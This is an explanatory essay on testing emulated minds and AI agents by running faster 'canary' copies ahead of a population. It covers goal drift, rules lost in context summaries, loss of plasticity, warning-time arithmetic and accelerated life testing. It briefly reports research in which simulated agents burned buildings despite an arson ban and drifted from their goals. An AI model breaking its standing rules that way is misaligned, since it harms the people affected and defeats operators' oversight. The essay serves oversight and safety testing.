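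Success fell as the tasks got longer, and the reasons for failure changed. Planning and memory errors came to dominate, including cases where the agent forgot a condition it was given at the start. Another language model assigned most of the causes. On 40 runs that human experts also labelled, it agreed well with them, scoring 0.84 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

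An agent can fail more often on longer tasks without drifting. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time throughout a task. It will finish 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. Its hazard rate per step is constant, but the longer task gives it more chances to fail. Drift in the strict sense means that the rate rises. As with the canaries, many short trials can replace a long one only if the rate is constant. The growing share of memory failures suggests that longer tasks do more than add chances to fail, since an agent has little opportunity to forget an early instruction in a three-step task.

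Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off. They tested three open models (two versions of Llama 3.1 and one of Qwen2) in conversations. At each turn, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words with those from GPT-4.1, which was given the same conversation and the user's original goal. They measured drift as the gap between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when the sets are identical.

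In one test, the model had to follow fixed rules, such as writing exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, while the user's requests increasingly conflicted with them. In another, the models played customers of shops and airlines. In both, the gap fluctuated around a steady level and did not keep growing. Reminding the model of the goal at the fourth and seventh turns of the customer conversations lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model.

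Dongre and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which each turn adds some drift and the conversation also pulls the AI back, more strongly the further it has strayed. Drift levels off where the two effects balance, at a level that depends on their sizes. Suppose, with invented figures, that each turn adds 2 units of drift and corrects 10% of what has built up. The drift approaches 20 units and is halfway there by about turn 7. If each turn instead adds 0.2 units and corrects 1%, the drift approaches the same 20 units but takes about 69 turns to get halfway. After eight turns, the drift is 11.4 units in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

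The experiments lasted only about 8 to 10 turns, so they could not have detected slower drift. Dongre and colleagues also tested for a pull towards the steady level by checking whether high readings tended to be followed by falls. Random noise produces the same pattern, because an unusually high reading usually precedes a lower one even if the average is slowly rising. Their results are good evidence against rapid, runaway drift in short conversations, but they provide little evidence about an agent that has worked for a month. Drift that levels off is also still a problem if the level is unacceptable.

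The evidence for endless decline comes mostly from a simulation, and the evidence for levelling off comes from short conversations with fairly small models. Neither shows how a long-running agent's hazard rate changes with age. To find out, researchers would need to run many copies of one agent for months and record how often each fails per step, early and late in its run.

### Rules lost in summaries

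An agent's memory failures often begin with compaction. A long run produces more text than the context window can hold, so the software around the model replaces the older part with a summary. That summary may leave out a rule from the first day, such as "never contact customers directly", if the rule seems unimportant when the summary is written.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, distinguishes long tasks, large context windows and the ability to keep information between sessions, which people often confuse. Each is possible without the others. For example, an agent with a small context window can complete a long task if its software summarises aggressively, but at some risk to correctness. Chen and colleagues also find that the surrounding software often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model does.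 A canary trial of an AI system therefore covers only the combination of model and software that the operators ran.

Repeated compaction can turn a small risk into a likely failure. Suppose an agent summarises its history once a day and each summary keeps a particular rule 99.9% of the time (an invented figure). After 30 days, 97% of copies still have the rule, but after three years only 33% do. A lost rule does not come back, because each new summary starts from the previous one. The chance of losing the rule is the same every day, so a large number of canaries would reveal the problem within a month if operators checked whether each copy still had the rule. If they waited for a copy to break the rule, they might see nothing, because the situation it covers might not come up.

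Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, cite recent work showing that agents lose constraints when their context is compacted. They add that information can drop out of an agent system while every component reports success. They propose measuring how strongly each message shapes the next, but have tested this only on records without such a fault, so they have not yet shown that it can detect one.

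A simple remedy is to keep the rules outside the history and give them to the model again at every step. The reminders in the Dongre experiment worked much like this. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and instead trained them specifically to remember. It says the trained model stayed aligned for longer.

Summaries can also help with safety. In May 2026, OpenAI began using short notes to carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation into later ones. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is good but leaves room for mistakes, and an agent that relied on such notes for years would build on those mistakes.

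Forgetting causes only some of the rule-breaking in long runs. In the simulated towns, the standing instructions included the rules, and the description of each criminal tool repeated the prohibition whenever an agent chose that tool. The Gemini agents saw the ban on arson and burned buildings anyway. Testing whether a copy remembers a rule therefore can't replace testing whether it follows the rule.

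### Systems that keep learning

An agent with a fixed model file can accumulate bad notes, but its ability to learn from new text doesn't change. A system that keeps training changes its own connections and can lose that ability. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta described this in *Nature* as loss of plasticity. They trained neural networks on long sequences of tasks and found that standard methods gradually stopped working.

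In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two other kinds, and so on through thousands of pairs. It classified about 89% of new pictures correctly on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the same as a much simpler linear model. The later tasks were no harder, so the network had become worse at learning. In a similar experiment with scrambled images of handwritten digits, networks improved from task to task at first, then steadily declined, so a short test would have suggested that experience was making them better at learning.

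The researchers linked the loss to several changes inside the networks. Some units stopped responding to any input, the connections grew very strong, and many of the remaining units duplicated one another's work. A new network has none of these problems because its connections are small and random. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly gives new random connections to a tiny fraction of the least useful units. With this change, networks kept learning through thousands of tasks.

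The result resembles Hanson's forecast that emulated minds will become rigid as they adapt, and it shows that learning alone can cause rigidity without hardware decay. The comparison is loose, though, because these networks were much smaller and simpler than a brain, and a network trained by a standard method need not age as a brain does.

Later work has made the problem look more manageable. Clare Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also in 2024, found several independent causes and showed that fixing just one was not always enough. Combining two common techniques, rescaling the signals in each layer and steadily shrinking the strength of the connections, worked well in their tests. In 2025 J. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues found that resetting individual connections worked in more kinds of network than resetting whole units did, including networks that rescale their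 signals as today's language models do.

Most of these experiments used small networks, so it is unclear whether a large language model that updated its connections every day for years would decline in the same way. Today's agents seldom face the problem because they usually store what they learn as text. Chen and colleagues' survey divides research on agents' memory into work on the context window and work on external storage, and only briefly discusses memory in the model's own connections.

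## How much warning does a faster-running canary give?

A failure that builds up over years would do much less harm if operators first saw it in a few copies older than the rest. Canaries that run at the same speed as the main population are older only by their head start. Running them faster increases that lead, and the increase depends more on the main population's speed than on the canaries'.

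### The warning-time formula

Suppose a flaw takes effect in every copy at subjective age A. The operators start the canaries on day zero at speed-up factor s_c. They start the main population h clock days later at speed-up factor s_p.

1. A canary gains s_c subjective days per clock day, so it reaches age A and fails after A/s_c clock days.
2. The population starts on day h and needs A/s_p clock days to reach the same age, so it fails on day h + A/s_p.
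3. The warning time W is the difference between these two dates:

W = h + A(1/s_p − 1/s_c)

If the canaries and the population run at the same speed, the bracketed term is zero, and the operators' only warning is the head start. If the population runs faster, the term is negative and the warning can disappear.

If canaries start seven days before the population and run at 100 times human speed, the flaw that acts at three years (1,095 days) makes them fail on day 11. A population running at human speed fails on day 1,102, so the operators have 1,091 days of warning, or nearly three years. The population has been running for only four days when the canaries fail.

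If the canaries run at 200 times normal speed and the population at 100 times, the canaries fail after five and a half days and the population on day 18, which gives about 12 days of warning. The canaries are twice as fast as before, but the warning is almost 90 times shorter because the population now goes through three years of operation in 11 days.

The table gives the warning in clock days for the same flaw and head start.

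| Population's speed-up factor | Canaries at the same speed | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 554.5 | 992.5 | 1,102.0 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 12.5 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.1 |

An infinitely fast canary would add A/s_p to the head start, which is the most that extra speed can add. A canary at twice the population's speed adds half of that maximum, and one at ten times the speed adds 90%. If the population runs at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical for emulations, a faster canary can add at most 26 hours of warning for a three-year flaw, so nearly all the warning has to come from the head start.

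Fast canaries still help when the population is also fast, because they reach a greater subjective age before the population starts. A canary running at s_c times human speed reaches a subjective age of s_c × h during a head start of h. A week at 200 times human speed covers 1,400 subjective days, so in the 12-day example the operators would see the failure on day six and could cancel the release. A week at 100 times human speed covers only 700 subjective days, too few to reach the flaw. To cover a 50-year career before release, canaries need 183 days at 100 times human speed, 18 days at 1,000 times and 26 minutes at a million times.

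### When copies fail at different ages

The formula assumes that every copy fails at the same age, as the HPE drives did. Agents are less regular, as the uneven runs of the simulated vending business showed. If failure ages vary, the first failure among a billion copies comes at a much younger age than the first among 1,000 canaries, because a larger group contains more extreme cases.

Suppose failure ages follow a Weibull distribution in which 63% of copies fail by three years and the shape parameter k is 10, so the risk rises very steeply with age. The typical age at the first failure in a group of N copies is three years divided by N^(1/k), or about 1.5 years for 1,000 canaries and 138 days for a population of a billion. If the canaries run at 100 times human speed and the population runs at human speed, the first canary fails on day 5 or 6 and the first ordinary copy on day 145. The operators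 then have about 139 days before the first failure in the population and about 1.9 years before 1% of it has failed.

A gentler rise in the failure rate makes the early warning worse. For k = 3, the first canary typically fails at a subjective age of 110 days, and the first of a billion copies fails at about one day. The canary's extra speed and the larger population cancel out, leaving operators with only their seven-day head start. They get nearly three years of warning before most of the population fails, but scattered failures may begin long before that.

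### Time to notice, diagnose and repair

Operators can use only the part of W that remains after they have noticed the failure, found its cause and repaired it. In the Google Cloud outage, engineers needed about 40 minutes. Anthropic's engineers took about three weeks to start investigating the misrouted requests, and the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran 15 days after the project office received the Israeli data. A warning of twelve days would have been more than enough for Google but too short in the other two cases.

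The operators also need to test the repair, and the only direct test is to run repaired canaries to the age at which the old ones failed, which takes another A/s_c days. In the example with 12.5 days of warning, this second run takes 5.5 days and leaves seven for everything else. If canaries run at exactly twice the population's speed, the time left after the second run is no more than the head start.

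Saved states could shorten the diagnosis. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, or every three seconds of clock time at 100 times human speed. Operators could restart a failed canary from shortly before the failure and repeat the failure while observing it with different instruments. They could also assign the diagnosis to fast-running emulations. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson says it is tempting to use faster emulations for any project that might take a substantial part of the economy's doubling time. These emulations would have to come from another template, because copies of the flawed one running at 1,000 times human speed would themselves reach three subjective years in 26 hours.

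Slowing the population also gives operators more time before the flaw acts. Suppose the flaw acts after five subjective years, the canaries run at 200 times human speed, and the population starts a week after them and runs at 100 times human speed. The canaries fail on day nine, when the population is 213 subjective days old. At full speed, the population has 16 days left. If the operators slow it to human speed, it has more than four years left, but it does only 1% as much work in the meantime.

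### How fast could an emulated brain run?

Hanson's estimates leave a lot of room for fast canaries. A brain has many cells that work at once, and each changes its signals far more slowly than an electronic circuit does. He therefore expects that operators could speed up an emulation by adding hardware, at a cost roughly proportional to speed. In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, he calls the highest speed at which this still holds the "top cheap" speed. He estimates it in two ways:

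- **Signal delay.** Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light. If delay is the limit, an emulation the size of a human brain could run between one million and 300 million times faster than the brain, and a smaller one could run faster still.
- **Computation.** A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. If a program could work out whether a neuron fires in 10,000 switching cycles, the emulation would run a million times faster than the brain.

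The 10,000 cycles are an assumption, since nobody has written the program. The switching time is that of the fastest known circuits, not ordinary processors. A 3-gigahertz processor takes about 3.3 microseconds to run 10,000 cycles, which would make the emulation about 6,000 times faster than a brain, not counting time spent fetching data from memory. Hanson warns that the cost of energy and cooling could lower the top cheap speed.

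Beyond that speed, cost rises faster than speed. He puts the absolute maximum at perhaps a billion times human speed, where the cost of any further increase becomes infinite. One reason to expect such a limit is that some steps in a computation have to wait for others. By Amdahl's law, if 1% of the work must happen in sequence, extra hardware can't make the whole computation more than 100 times faster.

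Within the cheap range, a subjective year costs about the same at any speed. In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Grace (2015) gives Hanson's reasoning that an emulation at twice the speed needs about twice the computing power but the same memory. A fast canary should therefore cost slightly less per subjective year, because it occupies its memory for less time. Running 1,000 canaries to the age of three takes 3,000 subjective years of computing, which a billion copies at human speed use in about 95 seconds. At 100 times human speed, the canaries would need as much computing power as 100,000 ordinary copies for 11 days, so the cost is hardly an obstacle if Hanson is right.

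A population that already runs near the top speed is a more serious problem. Hanson's typical emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed, which would leave room for canaries up to 1,000 times faster. He also expects speeds to clump at standard levels about eight times apart, partly because minds that often talk to each other need similar speeds. Canaries one level above the population would get seven-eighths of the maximum extra warning. But he expects managers and programmers to run faster than other workers, and if any of them run at the top speed, their canaries can be ahead only by their head start.

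### How fast do AI models run in 2026?

Operators of AI systems can speed up a canary much less. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. If an AI system's subjective time is the number of tokens it has processed, a canary on this service has a speed-up factor of at most 14 relative to a population on the standard one.

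Cerebras (2026), the chipmaker whose hardware runs the service, explains why higher speeds are hard to reach. A language model uses its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, for every token. Conventional graphics chips keep the weights in separate memory and must repeatedly move them to the processor, so with a large model they spend more time moving data than calculating. Splitting the model over more chips lets the system answer more users at once, but the chips have to synchronise at every layer, and beyond a certain number each extra chip makes a single answer slower. Operators therefore can't get an older canary just by spending more. Cerebras shortens the distance data travels by building each processor from a whole silicon wafer, with memory beside its 900,000 cores, and spreads the layers of GPT-5.6 Sol over several of these processors.

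According to Cerebras, the fast version uses the same weights, numerical precision and settings as the standard one. A canary has to match the population in these ways, and some faster systems don't. Taalas, a chip company, has wired a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, directly into a chip that produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, notes that the company stores the model's weights in only three or six bits, so the chip runs an approximation of the original. Operators could use it as a canary for other copies on the same kind of chip, but it would be weaker evidence about copies that run at full precision.

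Larger models run more slowly, although new hardware is narrowing the gap. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on Cerebras hardware. This was 23 times the median speed among providers and 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU-based cloud service. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports the company's claim that its next machine exceeds 4,400 tokens per second on GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model. Cerebras also claims over 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than 50 trillion parameters.

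Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, attribute the new machine's doubled speed to higher power and clock frequency, at about the same cost. Operators who received the new machines early could run their canaries on them, but the canaries would keep their lead only until the population moved to the new machines too. Customers want the speed for their own work, and OpenAI is offering Ultrafast to businesses for uses such as answering customers and fixing outages, with plans to widen access as capacity grows.

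Faster tokens also don't speed up everything an agent does. Cerebras found that the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.6 times faster than the standard one on a sample of professional tasks where quality matched. On difficult exam questions, where the model spends most of its time generating text, it was 6.9 times faster. If a flaw took a year of continuous work to appear, a canary 14 times faster would reach it in 26 days, and one 5.6 times faster would reach it in 65. Either would give a population running at standard speed at least 300 days of warning.

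The price of a subjective year also rises with speed today, unlike in Hanson's cheap range. Willison reports that in February 2026, Anthropic's fast mode cost $60 per million input tokens and $225 per million output tokens for long inputs, six times the ordinary $10 and $37.50. A billion output tokens would cost $225,000 instead of $37,500. The price may reflect what customers will pay as much as what speed costs to provide. A few canaries are affordable at this price, but running thousands for subjective years would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

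### Why young canaries can't replace an old one

Watching a thousand copies for a month doesn't show operators what one copy would be like after 83 years, even though the copies have run for 83 years in total. Each copy starts with the template's memories, not those another copy had at the end of its month, so the months don't add up to one long run.

Ageing is a serial computation, because a mind's state on day 31 depends on its state on day 30, and so on back to the start. Hanson would speed up an emulation by having more computers work on different parts of the same moment, but they can't work on day 31 until day 30 is finished. Running more copies is therefore interchangeable with running for longer only when the risk of failure doesn't change with age.

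Operators can skip ahead only when they can write down the later state directly, for example by setting a counter close to its limit or giving a chatbot the transcript of a long conversation. Nobody knows how to write down the state of a particular brain after 50 more years of experience. Operators have to run it through those years, and the highest available s_c determines how long that takes.

### Databases tested in simulated time

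Some database engineers already use a method called deterministic simulation testing to run their software through years of simulated operation before customers do. They run the real database code in a simulator that replaces the clock, network and disks with versions it controls. The simulator generates random work and random faults, such as lost messages and damaged disks, from a starting number called a seed. The same code with the same seed always does the same thing.

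FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes an early version of this approach. FoundationDB is a database that stores data across many machines, and its engineers simulate a whole cluster of them in a single-threaded program. One hour of simulation usually covers about ten hours of operation. The engineers run tens of thousands of simulations every night and estimate that the total so far is equivalent to about a trillion CPU-hours. That estimate gives extra credit for faults more intense than those in real use, so it doesn't measure only time.

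The simulator for TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, runs much faster. TigerBeetle's *We Put a Distributed Database In the Browser* reports that 3.3 seconds of simulation cover 39 minutes of operation, about 700 times real time, so one day covers about two years. TigerBeetle was then running ten simulators around the clock. Its *October in TigerLand* reports an expansion to 1,000 dedicated processor cores, which together simulate nearly 2,000 years of operation a day.

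The 2,000 years are a total across 1,000 cores, each running a different scenario. A single simulated cluster ages only about 700 days per day of real time, so simulating ten years of its life would take more than five days, however many cores the company bought. The other 999 cores mainly help find rare triggers.

The engineers also make rare faults common. TigerBeetle's harshest test damages up to 8% of disk reads and 9% of writes, far more than any working disk would. FoundationDB's engineers competed to invent the most productive fault. The winner was "swizzle-clogging", in which the simulator stops the network connections of a random group of machines one by one, then restores them in a random order. It was especially good at exposing faults that occur only in the rarest real cases.

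When a run fails, engineers can replay it exactly from its seed, find the cause, and test the fix against the same sequence of events. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* adds that the simulator inspects the internal state of every replica (each machine's copy of the data) as well as the answers customers would get, since a majority of replicas can keep answering normally while the rest are stuck. A canary mind could likewise do good work while something inside it was failing. But healthy replicas must hold identical data, byte for byte, and operators have no such rule for minds, which are supposed to change with experience.

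A database spends much of its time waiting for disks, networks and timers, and a simulator can speed it up by skipping those waits. An agent that waits hours for an email could be sped up in the same way. An emulated brain calculates all the time, even when the person is idle, so only faster hardware would speed it up. Simulation misses some failures, so both teams also test on real machines. TigerBeetle's engineers periodically insert as many as 100 billion transfers over ten days to see how the database handles growing files.

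### Has anyone proposed this for minds?

Nobody appears to have proposed in print running copies of an emulated mind ahead at high speed to find latent flaws before mass copying, though several writers have come close. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines someone who is unsure whether to take up meditation and makes a copy, possibly sped-up, that meditates for several years. If the copy likes the results, the original takes up meditation too. This also uses a copy to look ahead, but the aim is to choose a way of life, and the person already knows what to look for.

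In his paper on self-sacrificing groups of copies, Shulman also suggests exhaustively testing copies of one saved state, using staged situations and direct observation of their software, to learn where their loyalties lie. Those copies agree to end before their values can drift, so he doesn't need to know what old copies are like. jefftk (2013), in *The Impact of Running People on Computers*, notes that backups would allow randomised trials with the same person in both the treatment and control groups. If the copies also ran fast, another copy of the same age that had a different experience would be a good control for an old canary.

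Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, mentions both main ingredients of a faster-running canary. Operators could "test and retest" an emulation by restarting it from the beginning, and a team of emulations running 1,000 times faster could turn a four-year lead in an arms race into 4,000 years. She proposes spending those years designing safety measures and doesn't suggest using them to see how the emulations age.

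Work on AI agents is closer to a trial. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) recommends long simulated runs before deployment, because most of the models it tested did extremely well on single questions but many still drifted from their goals under pressure from their context. In *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026) propose monitoring a live agent and, when it shows signs of drift, running a mirrored copy in a sandbox that imitates its working conditions. Operators would test the copy on unfamiliar or extreme cases and use the results to correct the original. The proposal is only a concept and doesn't include a speed-up, but the copy would start at the live agent's age, while a fresh canary would have to run through the earlier years again.

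*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a test that simulates long-term use of an agent in less time. A program writes a timeline of 50 to 200 work sessions, each about 1,700 to 2,000 words long, in which facts accumulate, change and compete with similar ones. The agent goes through the sessions one after another, without the gaps that would separate them in real use. At one session a day, 200 sessions would take more than six months. At set points the researchers ask questions with known answers, and they prevent the questions from altering the agent's memory so that testing doesn't itself age the agent.

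Over 400 runs with six models and ten memory systems, accuracy generally declined as sessions went on, at rates that differed between memory systems. Agents did badly on questions that depended on a whole history of changes, such as how often a value had been revised, even when they were given the full history. In some runs, the researchers replaced the model that maintained the memory partway through and compared the result with a matched run that kept the original model. Where that model kept rewriting the memory, the replacement made the agent lose facts it had previously retained, while systems that stored and searched the original records were hardly affected. A canary that ran ahead with the old model would have given no warning of this loss, because the later replacement caused it.

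## When does a speeded-up run match an ordinary one?

The warning-time formula assumes that a canary running at 100 times human speed fails at the same subjective age as a copy running at human speed. Manufacturers make a similar assumption when they simulate years of use in a few months of testing, and they have learned when it doesn't hold. The assumption could hold exactly for a digital mind, which is rarely possible for a machine part. But several of the obvious ways to speed up a mind would also change how it ages.

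### Accelerated life tests

A product built to last for decades will seldom fail in a test of a few months. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a communications satellite whose builders may have only eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years. Engineers therefore run accelerated tests, in which they make parts fail sooner and then calculate how long they would last in normal use. They may raise the temperature or voltage, or simply use the product more often, which is the closest equivalent to running a mind faster.

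One such product is a bearing in a washing machine. Half of these bearings fail within 12 years if the owner washes eight loads a week. If a tester runs 112 loads a week, or 16 a day, half should fail within about 10 months. The acceleration factor is the ratio of the two rates:

acceleration factor = use rate in the test / use rate in normal life

Here it is 112/8, or 14. In both cases the typical bearing fails after about 5,000 loads.

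The calculation depends on reciprocity, which means that only the amount of use matters, not how quickly it occurs. Escobar and Meeker define this as the number of cycles to failure having the same distribution at every cycling rate. They consider this reasonable if each test cycle imitates real use and the product returns to its normal state before the next cycle begins. Reciprocity held approximately for electrical insulation when researchers raised the voltage frequency from 60 to 412 cycles a second. The insulation failed about 6.9 times sooner, which is the ratio of the two frequencies.

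Reciprocity breaks down if a tester doesn't let a toaster cool between slices, because heat builds up and the toaster fails after fewer slices than it would in a kitchen. Some parts of copying machines instead last for more copies when the machine prints faster, possibly because some products also deteriorate while idle and a faster machine spends less idle time per page.

When reciprocity fails, engineers often raise the ratio of use rates to a power p, which they estimate by testing at two or more rates. Reciprocity is the case p = 1. A small departure from it matters a great deal when the speed-up is large. Suppose a flaw acts at three subjective years in copies running at human speed, and the canaries run at 100 times that speed:

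| p | Acceleration factor | Clock day on which the canaries fail | Canaries' subjective age at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 63 | 17 | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 100 | 11 | 3 years |
| 1.1 | 158 | 7 | 1.9 years |

In the first row, the canaries behave like the copier parts. The operators would expect the main population to fail at 4.8 years, but it would fail 21 months earlier. In the last row, they would think the problem was more urgent than it is, which is a much less harmful mistake.

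Escobar and Meeker also insist that an accelerated test must produce the same failure that occurs in ordinary use, because harsh conditions can create new ones. In a test of plastic insulation at five voltages, the samples at the highest voltage failed in a different way, probably because heat built up, and the analysts had to leave those results out. In a test of light-emitting diodes, engineers at first kept the results from the harshest conditions and got physically impossible estimates of the diodes' normal life. Another team spent a lot of money removing a failure that would never have happened outside the test. If a product can fail in several ways, a test may also speed up each of them by a different factor, so no single factor describes the whole product.

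For these reasons, many engineers distrust large acceleration factors. The reliability specialist R. A. Evans, whom Escobar and Meeker quote, wrote in 1991 that a factor of 10 was not unreasonable but that much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination". By his standard, a canary run at 100 times human speed would be a poor test.

### The same computation at a different speed

Evans was writing about physical products, in which speed or heat changes what happens inside. A digital computer can do exactly the same work faster. At each step, the program calculates the mind's next state from its present state and any input that arrives at that step. Suppose operators start two copies from one template and give them the same inputs at the same steps. The copies will be identical after every step, because each does the same calculation on the same numbers.

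This argument doesn't depend on how long a step takes on the clock. If the emulation advances in steps of one simulated millisecond, three subjective years take about 95 billion steps. A flaw that acts after that many steps does so in both copies, whether each step takes a millisecond or ten microseconds of real time. Reciprocity then holds exactly, at any speed-up factor.

This is an inference from how computers work, and nobody has tried it on a mind. The closest practice is simulating databases in accelerated time. Kingsbury (2025), in *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, a report for the independent testing project Jepsen, adds that engineers have to control the order in which tasks run and any outside services, as well as the clock, disks and network. For an AI system, they would also have to control the random numbers that help pick each word.

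An exact match between the speeded-up run and an ordinary one would remove the guesswork that troubled Evans. Escobar and Meeker describe an electronic component held together by adhesive, designed for 50 °C and tested at 120 °C. Its acceleration factor could be anywhere from 12.9 to 46.4, depending on what the engineers assumed about the chemistry. By contrast, the operators set a mind's speed-up factor themselves, and the canary runs through all three years, so they don't have to extrapolate in time.

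The operators could also check the match without waiting for a failure, by giving a fast copy and a slow copy the same recorded inputs and comparing their saved states after equal numbers of steps. At 100 times human speed, a fast copy would get through a slow copy's first 30 days in 7.2 hours. If even one number didn't match, the copies would differ in something other than speed. Makers of ordinary products have no such check. Escobar and Meeker warn that test data usually reveal only the most serious errors in an acceleration model, and typically nothing about errors close to normal conditions.

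Identical states require identical inputs, though, and the operators can't record what the main population will experience in three years. But engineers define reciprocity by the distribution of failures, so it's enough for the canaries to encounter the same kinds of situations in the same proportions. Whether a fast canary can do that depends on its environment.

### How gaining speed can change the mind

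The argument also fails if operators save time by changing the computation. An emulation calculates the brain's activity in small steps, and the easiest way to speed it up is to take bigger ones. Suppose 36.8% of a neuron's charge remains after 20 milliseconds of leaking. A simple program with one-millisecond steps removes 5% at each step and ends with 35.8%. With five-millisecond steps, it does a fifth as many calculations but removes 25% at a time and ends with 31.6%. Canaries run with the longer step would be slightly different minds, with neurons that lose their charge faster than everyone else's, and nobody would know whether they aged in the same way.

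Lower precision is another tempting way to save computation, but it can hide a flaw completely. Take the invented learning rule that makes every connection 0.01% too strong each subjective day. After three years the connections in an ordinary copy are 1.12 times their correct strength. But suppose the canaries store these strengths as 16-bit numbers, a format that AI hardware often uses and that keeps only about three significant digits. If the program applies the daily change in one go, a strength of 1 becomes 1.0001, which rounds back to 1. The same thing happens every day, so the canaries' connections would never drift, and the canaries would reach old age without showing the flaw.

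Operators could also skip sleep, which would cut an emulation's computing by a third if it normally sleeps eight hours a day. But people who go without sleep deteriorate within days, so the canaries might break down from a cause that ordinary copies would never face. Restoring each canary to a rested state every morning could instead erase a slow change the operators wanted to detect.

The gaps in an AI agent's work are mostly waiting, and skipping them is harmless only if nothing would have changed in the meantime. Suppose the agent's software tidies its notes every night, and a canary does 14 days' work in one day. The canary's notes would be tidied once, while an ordinary copy's would be tidied 14 times over the same amount of work. If the tidying occasionally deletes something important, the canary would lose far less than the copies it represents.

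High speed can also cause timing faults. An emulation would probably run on many processors that exchange signals at every step. If each step simulates one millisecond, the processors have a millisecond to exchange signals at human speed, but only ten microseconds at 100 times human speed. A message that takes 50 microseconds would arrive in time in the main population but late in the canary. If the program waits for the message, the canary runs more slowly but is otherwise unaffected. If the program continues without it, the canary loses a signal and has a fault that the main population doesn't. A cautious designer would make the program wait.

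Other faults depend on elapsed real time, so they hardly affect a fast canary. HPE's defective drives failed after 32,768 hours with the power on. A canary at 100 times human speed would reach that subjective age in about two weeks, on drives that had run for only 328 hours. Random errors in memory chips also depend mostly on real time. If the fast canary uses the same amount of memory as an ordinary copy, it should encounter about a hundredth as many of these errors per subjective year, because it occupies the memory for a hundredth as long. Processor errors may not fall in the same way, because a fast canary uses more processors for a shorter time.

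Watching a canary can change it. If operators interview each canary once a subjective week, it will have had 156 interviews by the age of three, while ordinary copies will have had none. The interviews might make it anxious, or regular conversation with an attentive listener might keep it stable when the ordinary copies were not. Operators can avoid this by copying the canary, questioning the copy and leaving the original alone. AgingBench took a similar precaution by keeping its test questions out of the agents' memories. Operators can also read the canary's stored state directly, which leaves it unchanged provided that the inspection doesn't disturb the order in which the program performs its operations.

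### Copies that diverge

Even if operators avoid all these mistakes, a fast canary and an ordinary copy will soon behave differently. They handle different people and tasks, and tiny numerical differences alone can make them diverge. Computers round their results, so the order of an addition can affect the answer. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the computer starts with the first two numbers and 0.6 if it starts with the last two. Fast hardware often splits a sum across many processors, which may change the order.

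In a system as complicated as a brain, such a difference can grow. If it started at one part in 10^16 and doubled every subjective minute (an invented rate), it would be as large as the quantity itself after about 53 subjective minutes. In a language model, it might change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, after which the two conversations would diverge.

This divergence is much less serious than a longer time step or lower precision, because rounding errors with no consistent direction probably leave the odds of each possible life about the same. The operator therefore needs canaries whose range of outcomes matches the population's, but individual canaries don't have to match particular later copies.

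The operators then need more than one canary, since the three Gemini agents in the mixed simulated town had very different records. If 1,000 canaries reach the age of three and one has failed, the best estimate is that a million of a billion copies will fail by that age, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25,000 to 5.6 million. The trial also wouldn't help operators identify the copies at risk.

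A flaw that doesn't depend on a copy's experience, such as an overflowing step counter, affects every copy, so one canary is enough to find it.

### The Comet's test fuselage

The British de Havilland Comet, which entered service in 1952, was the first jet airliner with a pressurised cabin. Pressurising the cabin stretched the fuselage on each flight, and releasing the pressure relaxed it. Metal develops fatigue cracks when this happens often enough. De Havilland tested for fatigue faster than flying would allow by repeatedly pressurising and depressurising a fuselage on the ground. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the test fuselage lasted about 16,000 cycles at normal flight pressure. The company planned to use each aircraft for 10,000, so the result seemed to leave a comfortable margin.

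On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. On 8 April another was lost near Naples with 21 people on board. Investigators put a third Comet into a tank of water, filled its cabin with water, and repeatedly pumped in more to imitate the pressure of successive flights. The cabin failed at the corner of a window. The two lost aircraft had made far fewer flights than the test fuselage survived.

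| Fuselage | Earlier loaded to twice normal pressure? | Pressure cycles before failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test fuselage | Yes | About 16,000, after 2,000 or so at slightly above normal pressure |
| The Comet in the water tank | No | About 3,060 (1,230 flights, then 1,830 in the tank) |
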